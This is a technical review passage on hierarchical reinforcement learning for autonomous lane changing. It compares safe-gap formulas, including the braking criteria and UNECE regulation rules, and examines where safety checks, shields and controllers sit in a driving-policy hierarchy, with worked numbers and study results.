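The discount factor may be part of the reason. To overtake, the car first had to slow down, which lowered its reward, and the gain came only after about nine seconds. Zhang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8 per step, so a reward nine steps later keeps 13 per cent of its weight. In the first stage of training, the hierarchy's upper network chose a new target only after the car had reached the previous one, so each of its steps covered more time. If the program discounted once per choice, rewards several seconds away kept more of their weight.

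Outside driving, researchers disagree about what makes hierarchies work. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the proposed benefits one at a time on simulated walking, navigation and object handling. They attributed most of the advantage to better exploration. Agents without a hierarchy performed competitively when they used exploration methods modelled on hierarchical ones. This is compatible with the failed attempts of Zhang and colleagues, because making single actions more random is different from trying out a whole manoeuvre.

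*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) challenges this explanation. Hierarchical methods also do better when they learn from a fixed set of recorded data, without exploring, so they must have some other advantage. The paper attributes part of it to how a hierarchy derives its policies from the learned values.

On either account, the hierarchy helps an agent learn long tasks. The flat policies in the driving studies were safe largely because they had not learned to overtake. A flat policy that learned to do so might collide as rarely as a hierarchical one, or more often.

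### The same safety limits for every design

*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* comes closest to testing whether a hierarchy by itself lowers the collision rate. De Cooman and Suykens trained one flat policy and three hierarchical ones on a simulated three-lane motorway. All four had to stay within the same limits, set at each moment by a braking calculation. The first hierarchical policy performs one manoeuvre at a time, either a change of speed or a change of lane. The second can do one of each at the same time. In the third, called hybrid, the network sets the speed freely and picks a lane manoeuvre from a list.

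The researchers trained ten copies of each of the four designs and evaluated each copy in ten runs at a time. None crashed during training or evaluation. The training result is more informative because a new network acts almost at random, so it avoids crashes because of the limits and not because of anything it has learned, whether it has one level or two. These results come from a simulator in which the other drivers follow fixed rules with no randomness.

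Collisions aside, the hybrid design earned the highest average reward, but all four designs performed about equally well in tests at different traffic densities. The flat and hybrid policies did best in traffic denser than they had trained in. The hierarchical policies consistently changed lanes in about five seconds without overshooting, while the flat policy's lane changes varied widely in duration and were often too abrupt. The hierarchical policies also took 10 to 30 per cent longer to train.

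The simplest hierarchy was the slowest to learn, and unlike the flat policy, it cannot change speed during a lane change because it performs one manoeuvre at a time. It therefore cannot produce the only trajectory in the running example that required no reaction from the driver behind, which accelerated at 2 m/s² while changing lanes.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) contains similar evidence from traffic in which several vehicles learn together. Its hierarchy includes a safety filter based on control barrier functions. Almost all vehicles succeeded from the start of training, before the upper policy could have learned much. The hierarchy's contribution was faster learning. It needed at most 300,000 training iterations, while the researchers ran the competing methods for a million.

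### Comparisons that change two things at once

Many studies that report a safer hierarchy also add a safety component. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Huang, 2025) describes a system in which a module predicts the collision risk of each possible subgoal, and the upper level picks the best subgoal predicted to be safe. Huang reports faster learning and greater safety than traditional reinforcement learning. A difference between the whole system and a flat policy could come from the hierarchy, the prediction module or both. The same problem affects *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, whose system combines a choice of manoeuvres with a shield that blocks actions classed as high-risk.

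*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) separates the parts better, though it studies crossing an intersection rather than changing lanes. It compares a flat learned policy, model predictive control alone, and a combination in which a learned policy sets the target speed for the controller. Model predictive control repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the vehicle and carries out the start of the plan.

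Across three levels of difficulty, the flat policy collided in 24.7 per cent of runs. The controller alone had 6.5 per cent fewer collisions, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.146$), and the combination had 26.3 per cent fewer than the flat policy. The figures are consistent only if these reductions are relative, which puts the collision rates at about 23 and 18 per cent. The combination also reached its goal more often than either of the others, so the improvement did not come from waiting at the junction. Two levels did reduce collisions here, but the remaining collision rate is far from safe.

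The largest difference in favour of high-level decisions comes from *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), in which AI agents drive vehicles in a simulator. The agents' no-collision score was 0.905 when they chose high-level actions for the simulator's route planner to carry out, and 0.507 when they issued control commands directly. The paper attributes the difference to the simulator, which handles feasibility and the limits of vehicle motion when agents choose high-level actions.

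In a third arrangement, the agents chose a series of waypoints and a two-stage controller followed them. This system also had a level below the agent, but its no-collision score was only 0.285, and its vehicles left the drivable area more often than those under direct control. The controller could follow the waypoints, but the agents still had to choose waypoints that avoided other vehicles.

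## How to judge whether a gap is safe to enter

The four policies in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* never crashed because the software kept them within limits that depend on a formula for a safe gap. Any safety check on lane changes needs such a formula, because the software must compute which gaps are too small before it can block "change left". The formulas in use make different assumptions about the driver behind and about the ego vehicle.

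The test case is again the ego vehicle at 25 m/s, with a car 40 m behind it in the left lane travelling at 33 m/s. The three formulas that follow assume constant braking. A car that brakes at a steady rate $b$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2b)$ metres before it stops.

### Equal braking

De Cooman and Suykens assume that two cars in the same lane can both brake at the same maximum rate $b$. If they start at the same moment, the gap between them changes by the difference between their stopping distances. The check therefore requires

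$$\min\left(\Delta x,\ \Delta x + \frac{v_L^2}{2b} - \frac{v_F^2}{2b}\right) > \Delta x_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the gap, $v_L$ and $v_F$ are the speeds of the leading and following cars, and $\Delta x_{\text{safe}}$ is a minimum distance that the designer chooses. If the leading car is the faster one, the gap grows while both brake, so the present gap is the smallest and the minimum picks it out.

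Once the ego vehicle is in the left lane, it is the leading car. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit of a dry road, it stops in 39 m and the car behind stops in 68 m, which reduces the gap by 29 m and leaves 11 m. At 6 m/s² only 1.3 m remain, and at slightly weaker braking the cars collide. Assuming weaker braking makes the check stricter, so a designer who assumes that every car can brake hard gets a check that accepts smaller gaps. On a wet road where both cars manage only 4 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 58 m.

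The formula does not account for reaction time. At 33 m/s a car covers the remaining 11 m in a third of a second, less time than a human driver needs to see brake lights and press the pedal.

De Cooman and Suykens partly make up for this by repeating the test. Before a lane change, the software applies the formula as if the ego vehicle were already in the left lane at its present speed, and it ends the manoeuvre as soon as a later test fails. With $b$ at 8 m/s² and no extra margin, the manoeuvre fails the test after 1.4 s if the driver behind does not slow down. By then the ego vehicle has moved about half a metre sideways and is still inside its own lane, so it can turn back easily.

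### A late and gentle response from behind

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the driver behind slower to react and weaker on the brakes. In their definition, a gap is safe if the cars avoid a collision even when the front car brakes at its strongest rate $b_f$, while the rear car accelerates at $a_r$ for a response time $\rho$ and only then brakes, at its weakest rate $b_r$. The rear car's speed when it starts to brake is $u = v_r + a_r\rho$, and adding up the distances gives

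$$d_{\min} = \frac{\rho\,(v_r + u)}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the initial speeds of the rear and front cars. A negative result counts as zero. With no response time and equal braking rates, the formula reduces to the equal-braking criterion without its extra margin.

The formula depends on four parameters, whose values Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set. Suppose the response time is 1 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at no less than 4 m/s² and the front car at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car then travels 34 m before it brakes and 153 m while braking, and the ego vehicle, in front, stops in 39 m. The required gap is 148 m, nearly four times the gap in the example.

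The lane change would be unsafe even if the car behind could also brake at 8 m/s², because its driver would still take a second to react and the required gap would be 71.5 m.

### The rule in United Nations regulations

Many countries approve new vehicle types under regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers systems that change lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. It calls a situation critical if an approaching car in the target lane would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 s into the manoeuvre, to stay at least one second's travel behind the vehicle that has moved in. The smallest gap that is not critical is

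$$S = (v_{\text{rear}} - v_{\text{ego}})\,t_B + \frac{(v_{\text{rear}} - v_{\text{ego}})^2}{2a} + v_{\text{ego}}\,t_G$$

with $t_B = 0.4$ s, $a = 3$ m/s² and $t_G = 1$ s. In the example, the gap shrinks by 3.2 m before the driver behind brakes and by 10.7 m while the two speeds become equal. Another 25 m must remain at the end. The total is 38.9 m, so the system may enter the 40 m gap with about a metre to spare.

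Whether a 40 m gap is long enough depends on when it is measured. Under the regulation, the manoeuvre starts when the front tyre touches the lane marking, at least three seconds after the driver indicates. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the gap shrinks by 24 m in those three seconds. If it is 40 m when the driver indicates, it is only 16 m at the marking, and the system must call off the lane change. To be long enough at the marking, the gap must be about 63 m when the driver indicates, unless the driver behind slows down.

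The 2018 constants still appear to be in force. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a tolerance for critical situations among the January 2022 changes, but a meeting record on the site shows that the car industry's representative withdrew it before the vote. Summaries of later amendments, up to September 2025, include no new constants.

Newer regulations use the same rule with a longer delay in some cases. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It allows the 0.4 s delay only if the system has the full width of the approaching car in view for at least a second between starting to move sideways and reaching the marking. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 s and the required gap is 46.9 m, so the system may not enter. UNECE's Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, applies the same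 figures to ordinary lane changes. For a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a safe stop, the driver behind may have to brake at 3.7 m/s² and the delay is zero in some cases, which together would reduce the required gap in the example to 33.6 m.

The formula in Regulation No. 79 is plainly optimistic in treating any car faster than 130 km/h as if it were doing 130 km/h. Where there is no speed limit, as on parts of the German motorways, a car may approach at 180 km/h. The formula then allows the ego vehicle to pull out 50 m ahead of it, and the approaching driver would have to brake at 7.8 m/s² to avoid contact. The two newer regulations set no such cap for a car that the system has detected. A later change to the lane-keeping regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments*, also restricts ordinary lane changes to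 roads where it is possible to assess and handle an approaching vehicle's speed.

### One gap, different verdicts

| Criterion | Assumed response of the driver behind | Assumed motion of the ego vehicle | Required gap | Is 40 m enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal braking, 8 m/s² | Brakes at once at 8 m/s² | Brakes at 8 m/s² | 29 m | Yes, with 11 m left |
| Equal braking, 6 m/s² | Brakes at once at 6 m/s² | Brakes at 6 m/s² | 38.7 m | Yes, with 1.3 m left |
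| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, with the values above | Accelerates for 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² | Brakes at 8 m/s² | 148 m | No |
| UN Regulation No. 79 | Brakes at 3 m/s² after 0.4 s | Holds its speed | 38.9 m | Yes, with 1.1 m left |
| UN Regulation No. 171, longer delay | Brakes at 3 m/s² after 1.4 s | Holds its speed | 46.9 m | No |

The equal-braking rows leave out the designer's extra margin, and adding 2 m would change the second "yes" to a "no". The rule of Makantasis and colleagues against entering ahead of a faster car would exclude the gap whatever its length.

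The same decision in the same traffic is therefore allowed or forbidden depending on what the designer assumes about other people. But the driver behind accounts for little of the difference between 39 m and 148 m. If that driver speeds up for a second and then brakes at only 4 m/s², as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pessimistically assume, while the ego vehicle holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 9 m in the first second and by 12.5 m after that. A gap of 21.5 m would then be enough to avoid contact. Most of the 148 m allows for the ego vehicle itself making an emergency stop just after moving in.

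The UN rule does not cover that emergency stop. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it enters the lane, a driver behind who reacts in 0.4 s and brakes just as hard needs a gap of 42.2 m to avoid a crash, but the rule requires only 38.9 m. Once the driver behind has slowed to 25 m/s and is 25 m back, they have a full second to react if they can brake as hard as the ego vehicle.

### Too cautious to merge

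Strict criteria can prevent lane changes in dense traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to join a queue of cars moving at 20 m/s, the same speed as its own. At this speed, a normal driver in the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following rule described earlier, leaves about 34 m to the car in front. With the same parameter values as before, the formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues requires 56.5 m behind the ego vehicle alone, which is more than the entire space. The ego vehicle therefore cannot join until a driver leaves an unusually large gap.

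The equal-braking criterion has the opposite defect, because at equal speeds it requires only the designer's margin. A car 4.5 m long may therefore move into the middle of the 34 m gap, with about 15 m in front and behind. If it then has to brake hard, the driver behind must react within about three quarters of a second. When the car behind in the target lane is travelling at the same speed, UNECE requires one second's travel between it and the ego vehicle, which is 20 m here. That leaves less than 10 m to the car in front, so in practice the driver behind would have to drop back before the ego vehicle moved in.

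Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want an "agile" driving policy, because an overly defensive one would confuse human drivers and block traffic. They give the example of a bad rule that lets a car change lanes into a gap only if no other driver would have to adjust.

In the example, though, their own formula is stricter than the rule they reject. The accelerating lane change described earlier ends with both cars at 33 m/s and 24 m apart. It passes the rejected rule because it requires nothing of the driver behind, but their formula, with the values used here, requires a gap of 119 m at that speed. The rejected rule is lenient here because it ignores what happens if the ego vehicle suddenly brakes.

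UNECE Regulation No. 157 allows an automated car to make an approaching driver brake at up to 3 m/s² when the traffic situation requires it. But the car should try not to make the driver slow down at all, particularly when the lane change is not urgent, such as when overtaking a slower vehicle, the regulation's own example. This probably means that the ego vehicle behind its truck should wait or speed up first, even though the formula permits the gap.

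Sensor range also limits when a car may change lanes. UNECE Regulation No. 79 requires lane-changing systems to detect cars up to at least 55 m behind. If the system detects no car, it must still allow for one travelling at 130 km/h just out of range, so with 55 m sensors it may change lanes only at 23.5 m/s or more. An ego vehicle that has slowed to the truck's 20 m/s would need a range of 70 m to pull out into an apparently empty lane. There are exceptions for countries with lower speed limits and for cases where the system detects a car and calculates that the gap is long enough. The simulated car of Makantasis and colleagues senses only 60 m behind, so it could not apply a 148 m criterion.

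Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond to the charge of over-caution by arguing that the parameters control the trade-off between safety and traffic flow. If the front car's braking is assumed to have no limit, every car ahead must be treated as standing still, and traffic could not flow. If the assumed limit is too low, a front car can brake harder than assumed, and the proof of safety no longer applies. They therefore want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ by road condition and between robotic and human drivers, since a robotic car usually reacts faster and can brake more effectively.

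This works well when the ego vehicle is the one following. With the general values, it should be 92 m behind the truck, so at 40 m it is too close. With a response time of 0.2 s and braking as strong as the truck's 8 m/s², the required distance falls to about 20 m. But when the ego vehicle cuts in, the formula uses the response time of the human driver behind, which better software in the ego vehicle cannot shorten.

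The ego vehicle can control how hard it brakes after moving in. UNECE Regulation No. 171 limits deliberate braking during a lane change to 2 m/s² and requires the system to account for this braking when it assesses the gap. If the driver behind has too little room at the end of the lane change, the system must also not brake any harder for at least two seconds. If the ego vehicle kept to 2 m/s² until the speeds were equal, which takes seven seconds with the pessimistic driver behind, the required gap would fall from 148 m to 46 m. However, both provisions have an exception for an imminent collision, and 46 m is too little if the ego vehicle has to make an emergency stop in its new lane.

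## Where a safety check can sit in the hierarchy

A gap criterion works only if some part of the software applies it and can overrule the learned policy. Designers have placed this check before the decision, inside the manoeuvre, or in the controller that executes it. A later check can better account for how the car will actually move, but it leaves less time and fewer alternatives. Wherever the check sits, the designer must also decide what the car does when no option passes.

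### Blocking the decision

*High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018) puts formal verification between a learned policy and the manoeuvre, because the policy may choose unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which the software goes through the actions in descending order of learned value and carries out the first one that passes. In the first worked example, changing left had a value of −11.95 and keeping the lane −20.9, so the software checks the lane change first. If the gap on the left is too short, it rejects the lane change and the car stays behind the truck.

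Masking the unsafe actions beforehand gives the same result, but the mask also has to apply while the program learns. In the Bellman equation, a state's value depends on the best action in the next state, and without a mask that action may be one the check forbids. Suppose the best permitted action in the next state is worth −20, but the network estimates a forbidden lane change at −10. The update then uses −10, and because the car never carries out that lane change, no experience corrects the estimate. The policy learns to drive alongside gaps that it is not allowed to enter. De Cooman and Suykens therefore mask the update as well, a method called constrained Q-learning.

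The check that Mirchevska and colleagues use relies on other drivers to brake for any vehicle that is at least partly in their lane. It does not cover drivers who react late or close the gap to keep the ego vehicle out. Yan and colleagues tested a check of this type and several alternatives on a simulated two-lane road. In one version, a car in the next lane could force its way across when the ego vehicle came near. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

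| Design | Ordinary traffic | With forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Learned policy with a limit on the average cost | 96.9% | 37.9% |
| Rule-based driver overrides unsafe actions | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Highest-valued action that passes the check | 100% | 38.0% |
| The same check with lane mapping | 100% | 87.5% |
| Full system of Yan and colleagues | 100% | 92.9% |

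In ordinary traffic, the check removed every collision, but when other cars forced their way in, it did no better than a limit on the average cost. Most of the recovery came from the lane mapping, which treats a car close to the lane line as relevant to both lanes. Without the mapping, the check does not account for a car drifting across, like the third car in the earlier example. With the mapping but without the layer that enforces the check, only 38.8 per cent of runs ended without a collision.

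The full system checks four gaps, those ahead and behind in both the car's own lane and the next one. Each gap is either long enough or too short, which gives 16 combinations, and a table lists the permitted actions for each. The policy can speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lane. If its first choice is forbidden, the software switches to another network that learned to drive without that action, rather than taking the same network's second choice. There are 11 networks, one for every set of at least two of the four actions.

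When all four gaps are too short, the table permits only holding the present speed. That may be the least bad choice if the car behind is very close, but nobody has shown that it is safe, and it leads to a collision if the truck ahead is braking. On a road with more than two lanes, the system had no collisions in ordinary traffic but collided in 13.4 per cent of runs with forced lane changes. The ego vehicle never exceeded 10 m/s (36 km/h), and it received exact positions and speeds from the simulator. A car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 8 m from 10 m/s, but needs about 52 m from the 25 m/s used in the running example. The results support a lower collision rate in slow traffic, but they do not guarantee safety on a motorway.

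### Predicting one movement or all of them

A safety check on the decision depends on its predictions of what other drivers will do. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a supervisor that predicts a single choice for each driver. In their test, two cars drive one behind the other at 5.56 m/s (20 km/h). The driver of the second car wants to drive at 12.5 m/s and may pull out in front of the ego vehicle, which is approaching in the other lane.

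The prediction comes from regret theory, in which people comparing two options are swayed by the regret they expect to feel. The modelled driver weighs the time lost behind the slow car against the harm of a collision, which grows with the square of the approaching car's speed. The driver estimates the chance of pulling out safely as the time to collision divided by 3.5 s, capped at 1. With the fitted values, a driver in this test pulls out in front of a car doing 12.5 m/s if that car is more than about 2.5 s, or 17 m, away.

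Whenever the policy picks an action, the supervisor projects the cars' positions 0.7 s ahead. If the ego vehicle would come too close to another car, the supervisor replaces a lane change with staying in the lane, and speeding up with slowing down. The program stores the rejected action as if it had caused a collision, so the network learns to avoid it.

After ordinary training, the policy still collided in 3.46 per cent of trials. With the supervisor, the car had no collisions during 1,500 training runs, and the researchers report none for the trained policy. But the simulated drivers made their choices with the same model that the supervisor used to predict them, so it could predict their decisions exactly. Real drivers would be harder to predict. The researchers fitted the model to one person's decisions in a driving simulator, and it matched only 83.33 per cent of those decisions. Every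 training run also began with the cars in the same positions.

The supervisor's short horizon is a separate weakness. In the running example, the 40 m gap to the car behind shrinks by only 5.6 m over the 0.7 s horizon. If the supervisor's limit is the 18 m that the researchers list as a safety threshold, it does not intervene until the gap is 23.6 m, after about two seconds. Their simulated car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s, so by then it has covered 3.7 m and the lane change is nearly complete. If the policy then tries to speed up, the supervisor makes the car slow down, which brings the car behind closer.

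*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) computes all the positions that another vehicle could occupy while it stays within stated physical limits and traffic rules, instead of guessing what its driver will do. A safety layer removes every action whose planned motion would overlap any of these positions, and the policy chooses among the rest.

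Suppose the car behind can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its driver keeps to a limit of 130 km/h. Its front bumper could be anywhere on a 5 m stretch of road after one second, and anywhere on a 43 m stretch after three. After five seconds, it could be up to 178 m from where it started. If the ego vehicle changes lanes at constant speed, its rear bumper is then 165 m from that same point, so the two could collide and the action fails the check. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² for the first four seconds, its rear bumper is at 189 m and the action passes with 11 m to spare.

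If the car behind ignored the speed limit, it could cover 190 m, and even the accelerating lane change would fail the safety check by a metre. The result therefore depends on whether the software may assume that the other driver obeys the limit. A prediction that covers all legal movements protects the car from unexpected legal driving but not from speeding.

The set of possible positions keeps growing, so almost any plan eventually overlaps it. If the software had to verify a plan for all future time, it would never let the car change lanes in traffic. Krasowski and colleagues therefore add a fail-safe controller, which takes over when no action passes the check and whose safety the software has also verified. The table of Yan and colleagues also has a last resort, but nobody has verified it.

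The researchers trained and tested their system on recorded motorway traffic and found that the trained agents did not cause collisions, which is a narrower result than finding no collisions at all. In a replay, other drivers cannot brake for the ego vehicle because it was not in the original traffic, so one of them may hit it from behind even when the agent is not at fault.

A successor paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff), extends the approach to intersections and tests each high-level action against states from which the car can always brake to safety. Of the checks on decisions, this one and its predecessor come closest to a strict safety guarantee, because they combine stated assumptions about other vehicles with a fallback that stays available. Checking at the decision level also limits them, since the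 car can use only the manoeuvres on the policy's list, and the proof holds only if the software below drives the motion that the check approved.

### Building the check into the manoeuvre

A lane change takes several seconds, and a gap that was long enough at the start may become too short before the end. De Cooman and Suykens therefore build the check into the definition of the manoeuvre. They remove every state that fails the braking criterion from the option's initiation set and add it to the states in which the option ends. "Change left" is then unavailable while the gap is too short. The software repeats the test at every time step and ends the manoeuvre if the gap becomes too short. While the option runs, its speed and steering targets must also stay within the limits.

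The test assumes that the ego vehicle is already in the new lane at its current speed and that every other vehicle is where it is now. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², the 40 m gap in the running example passes the test, even though the cars would collide after five seconds at constant speed.

Repeating the test makes up for much of this. When the test fails after 1.4 s at constant speed, the truck is 33 m ahead and the criterion requires only 14 m, so the car may return to its old lane. It can do so with "change right", which in this design steers to the nearest lane centre on the right. For a car that has begun to drift left, that is the middle of its old lane.

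If the ego vehicle instead accelerates at 2 m/s², the required gap shrinks faster than the real one:

| Time since the start | Gap to the car behind | Gap the criterion requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 29 m |
| 1 s | 33 m | 22.5 m |
| 2 s | 28 m | 15.5 m |
| 4 s | 24 m | 0 m |

The lane change never fails the test and is completed. The same decision in the same traffic therefore leads to an aborted or a completed manoeuvre depending on the trajectory, and a single check at the start could not have distinguished the two cases.

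Options that can end at any moment also need a suitable learning rule. De Cooman and Suykens use intra-option learning, which updates at every time step instead of once per option. Their reward penalizes following too closely, so a close approach three seconds into a lane change lowers the value of lane changes from that state.

The researchers added an emergency option that can start in any state, so the policy always has something to choose. It brakes as hard as the limits allow and tries to hold the car's sideways position. If the car is already outside the limits, the option moves it towards the nearest permitted speed and position. Although the option is always available, De Cooman and Suykens do not prove that it avoids collisions. For example, a car that brakes halfway through a lane change and holds its sideways position stays across two lanes.

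The third car from the earlier example shows another limit. The imagined state keeps that car in the far-left lane, so the check allows the ego vehicle into the middle lane until the other car's drift is detected. Set-based prediction would include the drift from the start as one of the other driver's possible movements, but it would also reject many lane changes that turn out to be harmless.

The flat policy, which had the same limits but no options, was as crash-free as the others, so the limits account for the safety and the options for the smooth lane changes. The researchers limit their claim of complete safety to "the used simulation environment". Drivers there are predictable, which makes it much easier for a repeated check to react in time.

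### Leaving safety to the controller

*A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes H-CtRL, a system that handles safety at its lowest level. This level has nine planners that differ only in target speed, from 0 to 9 m/s. A deep Q-network picks a planner once a second, and that planner computes steering and acceleration ten times a second by minimising a cost under constraints on the car's motion and on safety. The researchers state that these planners guarantee the safety of the whole system.

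The tests used an intersection and a roundabout, with other traffic replayed from recordings. Each way of choosing a planner was run 100 times at each location, with a limit of 50 s per run.

| Choice of planner | Intersection: collisions | Intersection: completed | Roundabout: collisions | Roundabout: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 m/s | 7% | 24% | 5% | 17% |
| Always 9 m/s | 59% | 9% | 47% | 22% |
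| Random | 36% | 17% | 32% | 28% |
| Learned | 10% | 85% | 8% | 91% |

The planner collided in 59 per cent of runs, so it does not guarantee safety. Li, Sun and colleagues explain that a planner with a high target speed is penalised so heavily for slowing down that it gives up safety to get past an obstacle. The theorem they cite shows only that the optimisation converges to a local optimum. If the penalty for a dangerous position is large but finite, that optimum may still be a dangerous position. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable, since the recorded vehicles could not react.

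In this case the learned level reduced collisions. Compared with a random choice among the same nine planners, it cut them from 36 to 10 per cent at the intersection and from 32 to 8 per cent at the roundabout. The planners did not enforce safety themselves, so the reduction came from learning when to slow down. The slowest planner in the table had even fewer collisions, but it rarely finished in time.

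*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter kind of controller for motorway traffic, a planner that combines model predictive control with control barrier functions. Above the planner, a small language model reads a written description of the nearby vehicles and chooses between changing left, keeping the lane and changing right. The researchers kept most of the model fixed and trained its final layer by reinforcement learning.

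The planner looks ten steps of 0.2 s ahead and chooses the lowest-cost series of commands that satisfies all the constraints. It carries out only the first command and then plans again.

The control barrier function supplies the safety constraint by limiting how fast $h$, which is negative in unsafe states, may fall. For a vehicle ahead, Shu and colleagues use

$$h = \Delta x - \alpha v - r$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance to that vehicle, $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed, and $\alpha$ and $r$ are constants. At each step, $h$ may lose at most 80 per cent of its value.

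With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ s and $r = 5$ m, $h$ is 10 m when the truck is 40 m ahead and the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s. The constraint lets $h$ fall to 2 m in the next 0.2 s. At a closing speed of 5 m/s it falls by only 1 m, so the constraint has no effect yet. The constraint takes effect when $h$ reaches about 1.25 m, and the car then has to brake at about 4 m/s² even though the truck's speed has not changed. A constraint of this kind therefore allows normal driving until $h$ is small, then requires firm braking.

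If another car then cuts in 10 m ahead, also at 25 m/s, $h$ drops to −20 m, and the constraint requires it to be at least −4 m one step later. Braking at 8 m/s² for 0.2 s raises $h$ by less than 2 m, so no command satisfies the constraint, and the optimisation returns no command in an emergency.

The usual remedy is a slack variable $\varepsilon$, which turns the constraint into

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge 0.2\,h(x_k) + \varepsilon$$

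The planner may make $\varepsilon$ negative, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the slack. In the example, it would need a slack of about −14 m to have a solution, and it could then brake. However, the constraint is no longer a hard limit. Because the penalty is finite, the planner may also violate the constraint when it could have complied, if that saves enough effort or keeps the car closer to its target speed.

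Shu and colleagues put "Safety Guarantees" in their paper's full title. They compared the system with two others whose planners have no slack, using 100 runs of 60 s on three lanes at each traffic density.

| System | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, with slack | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| SO-DM, without slack | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| DRB-FSM, without slack | 29% | 10% | 2% |

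The figures are success rates. A run fails if the car collides or if an "unsolvable issue" occurs, so the 16 per cent of runs that fail in dense traffic may not all be crashes. The researchers say the other two systems do poorly mainly because their planners lack slack and so brake too late or find no solution. But those systems also use a different method to decide when to change lanes, so the table does not isolate the effect of slack.

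In a harder set of tests, with four or five lanes and runs of 30 s, the success rate fell from 97.5 to 92.5 to 80 per cent as the traffic became denser. A version with a lower penalty on slack, which let the planner violate the constraints more freely, drove faster and had success rates of 90, 87.5 and 77.5 per cent. These rates are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests 40 runs per setting. If so, the two versions failed 12 and 18 times in 120 runs each, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in three.

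A third option, besides strict constraints and slack, is a constraint that describes a set the car never has to leave, so that a solution always exists. Krasowski and colleagues build their check this way. The guarantee holds only while other drivers stay within the assumed movements, and a car that cuts in 10 m ahead at 25 m/s may well break that assumption. Even a system with a proof therefore needs a response for such cases, and violating the constraint as little as possible is a sensible one. Shu and colleagues, by contrast, allow slack all the time, so there are no conditions under which their planner is certain to avoid a collision.

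### Learning what is dangerous

Engineers wrote the formulas behind all these checks and behind the risk score of Jin and colleagues. A program can also learn to estimate danger. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) did this for both levels of a hierarchy in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, but their tasks were a simulated robot walking through a maze and a robot arm pushing an object, not driving.

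The upper policy repeatedly sets a nearby subgoal, and the lower policy moves the robot towards it. One network estimates the probability that a subgoal is safe, which steers the upper policy away from dangerous ones. Another predicts how the robot will move, so the lower policy can train on predicted steps and be penalised for those that end in danger. A further term, which grows when the expected cost exceeds the limit, discourages subgoals that are safe in themselves but that the robot can reach only by a dangerous route.

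The researchers also removed the safety terms one level at a time. Safety terms at the upper level reduced the cost substantially. Without them at the lower level, however, the robot could still break the rules on its way to a safe subgoal, because a subgoal, like the decision "change left", does not specify the route. The robot's cost also varied more between runs.

The assurance here is a limit on the average cost. In one maze, the robot incurred a cost of 1 for every step too close to a wall, and the limit was 25 per episode of at most 500 steps. The system reached its goal in 88 per cent of episodes at an average cost of 15.2. The reported spread across five training runs was ±17.3, so some of them may have exceeded the limit. Several flat policies also stayed within the limit, but mostly by standing still, much as flat driving policies avoid crashes by staying in their lane.

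Krasowski (2024) adds in her dissertation that methods of this kind do not guarantee safe behaviour in states unlike those in training. A learned estimate also starts out inaccurate. After 30,000 random steps, the danger network of Gorbov and colleagues detected only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states in the maze, and it needed about 500,000 steps to perform competently. The braking criterion of De Cooman and Suykens, by contrast, applied from the first step of training.

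## What a guarantee for the whole car would have to assume

A braking criterion or a set-based prediction proves something about computed trajectories. To turn that into a guarantee for a real car, the designer needs five premises:

1. The car stays within a known distance of its planned trajectory.
2. The predicted positions of other road users include every position they may actually reach.
3. At every step the car has a fallback manoeuvre that avoids those positions and ends in a state it never has to leave.
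4. The measured positions and speeds of other road users are correct within known bounds.
5. The check finishes before the car has to act on its result.

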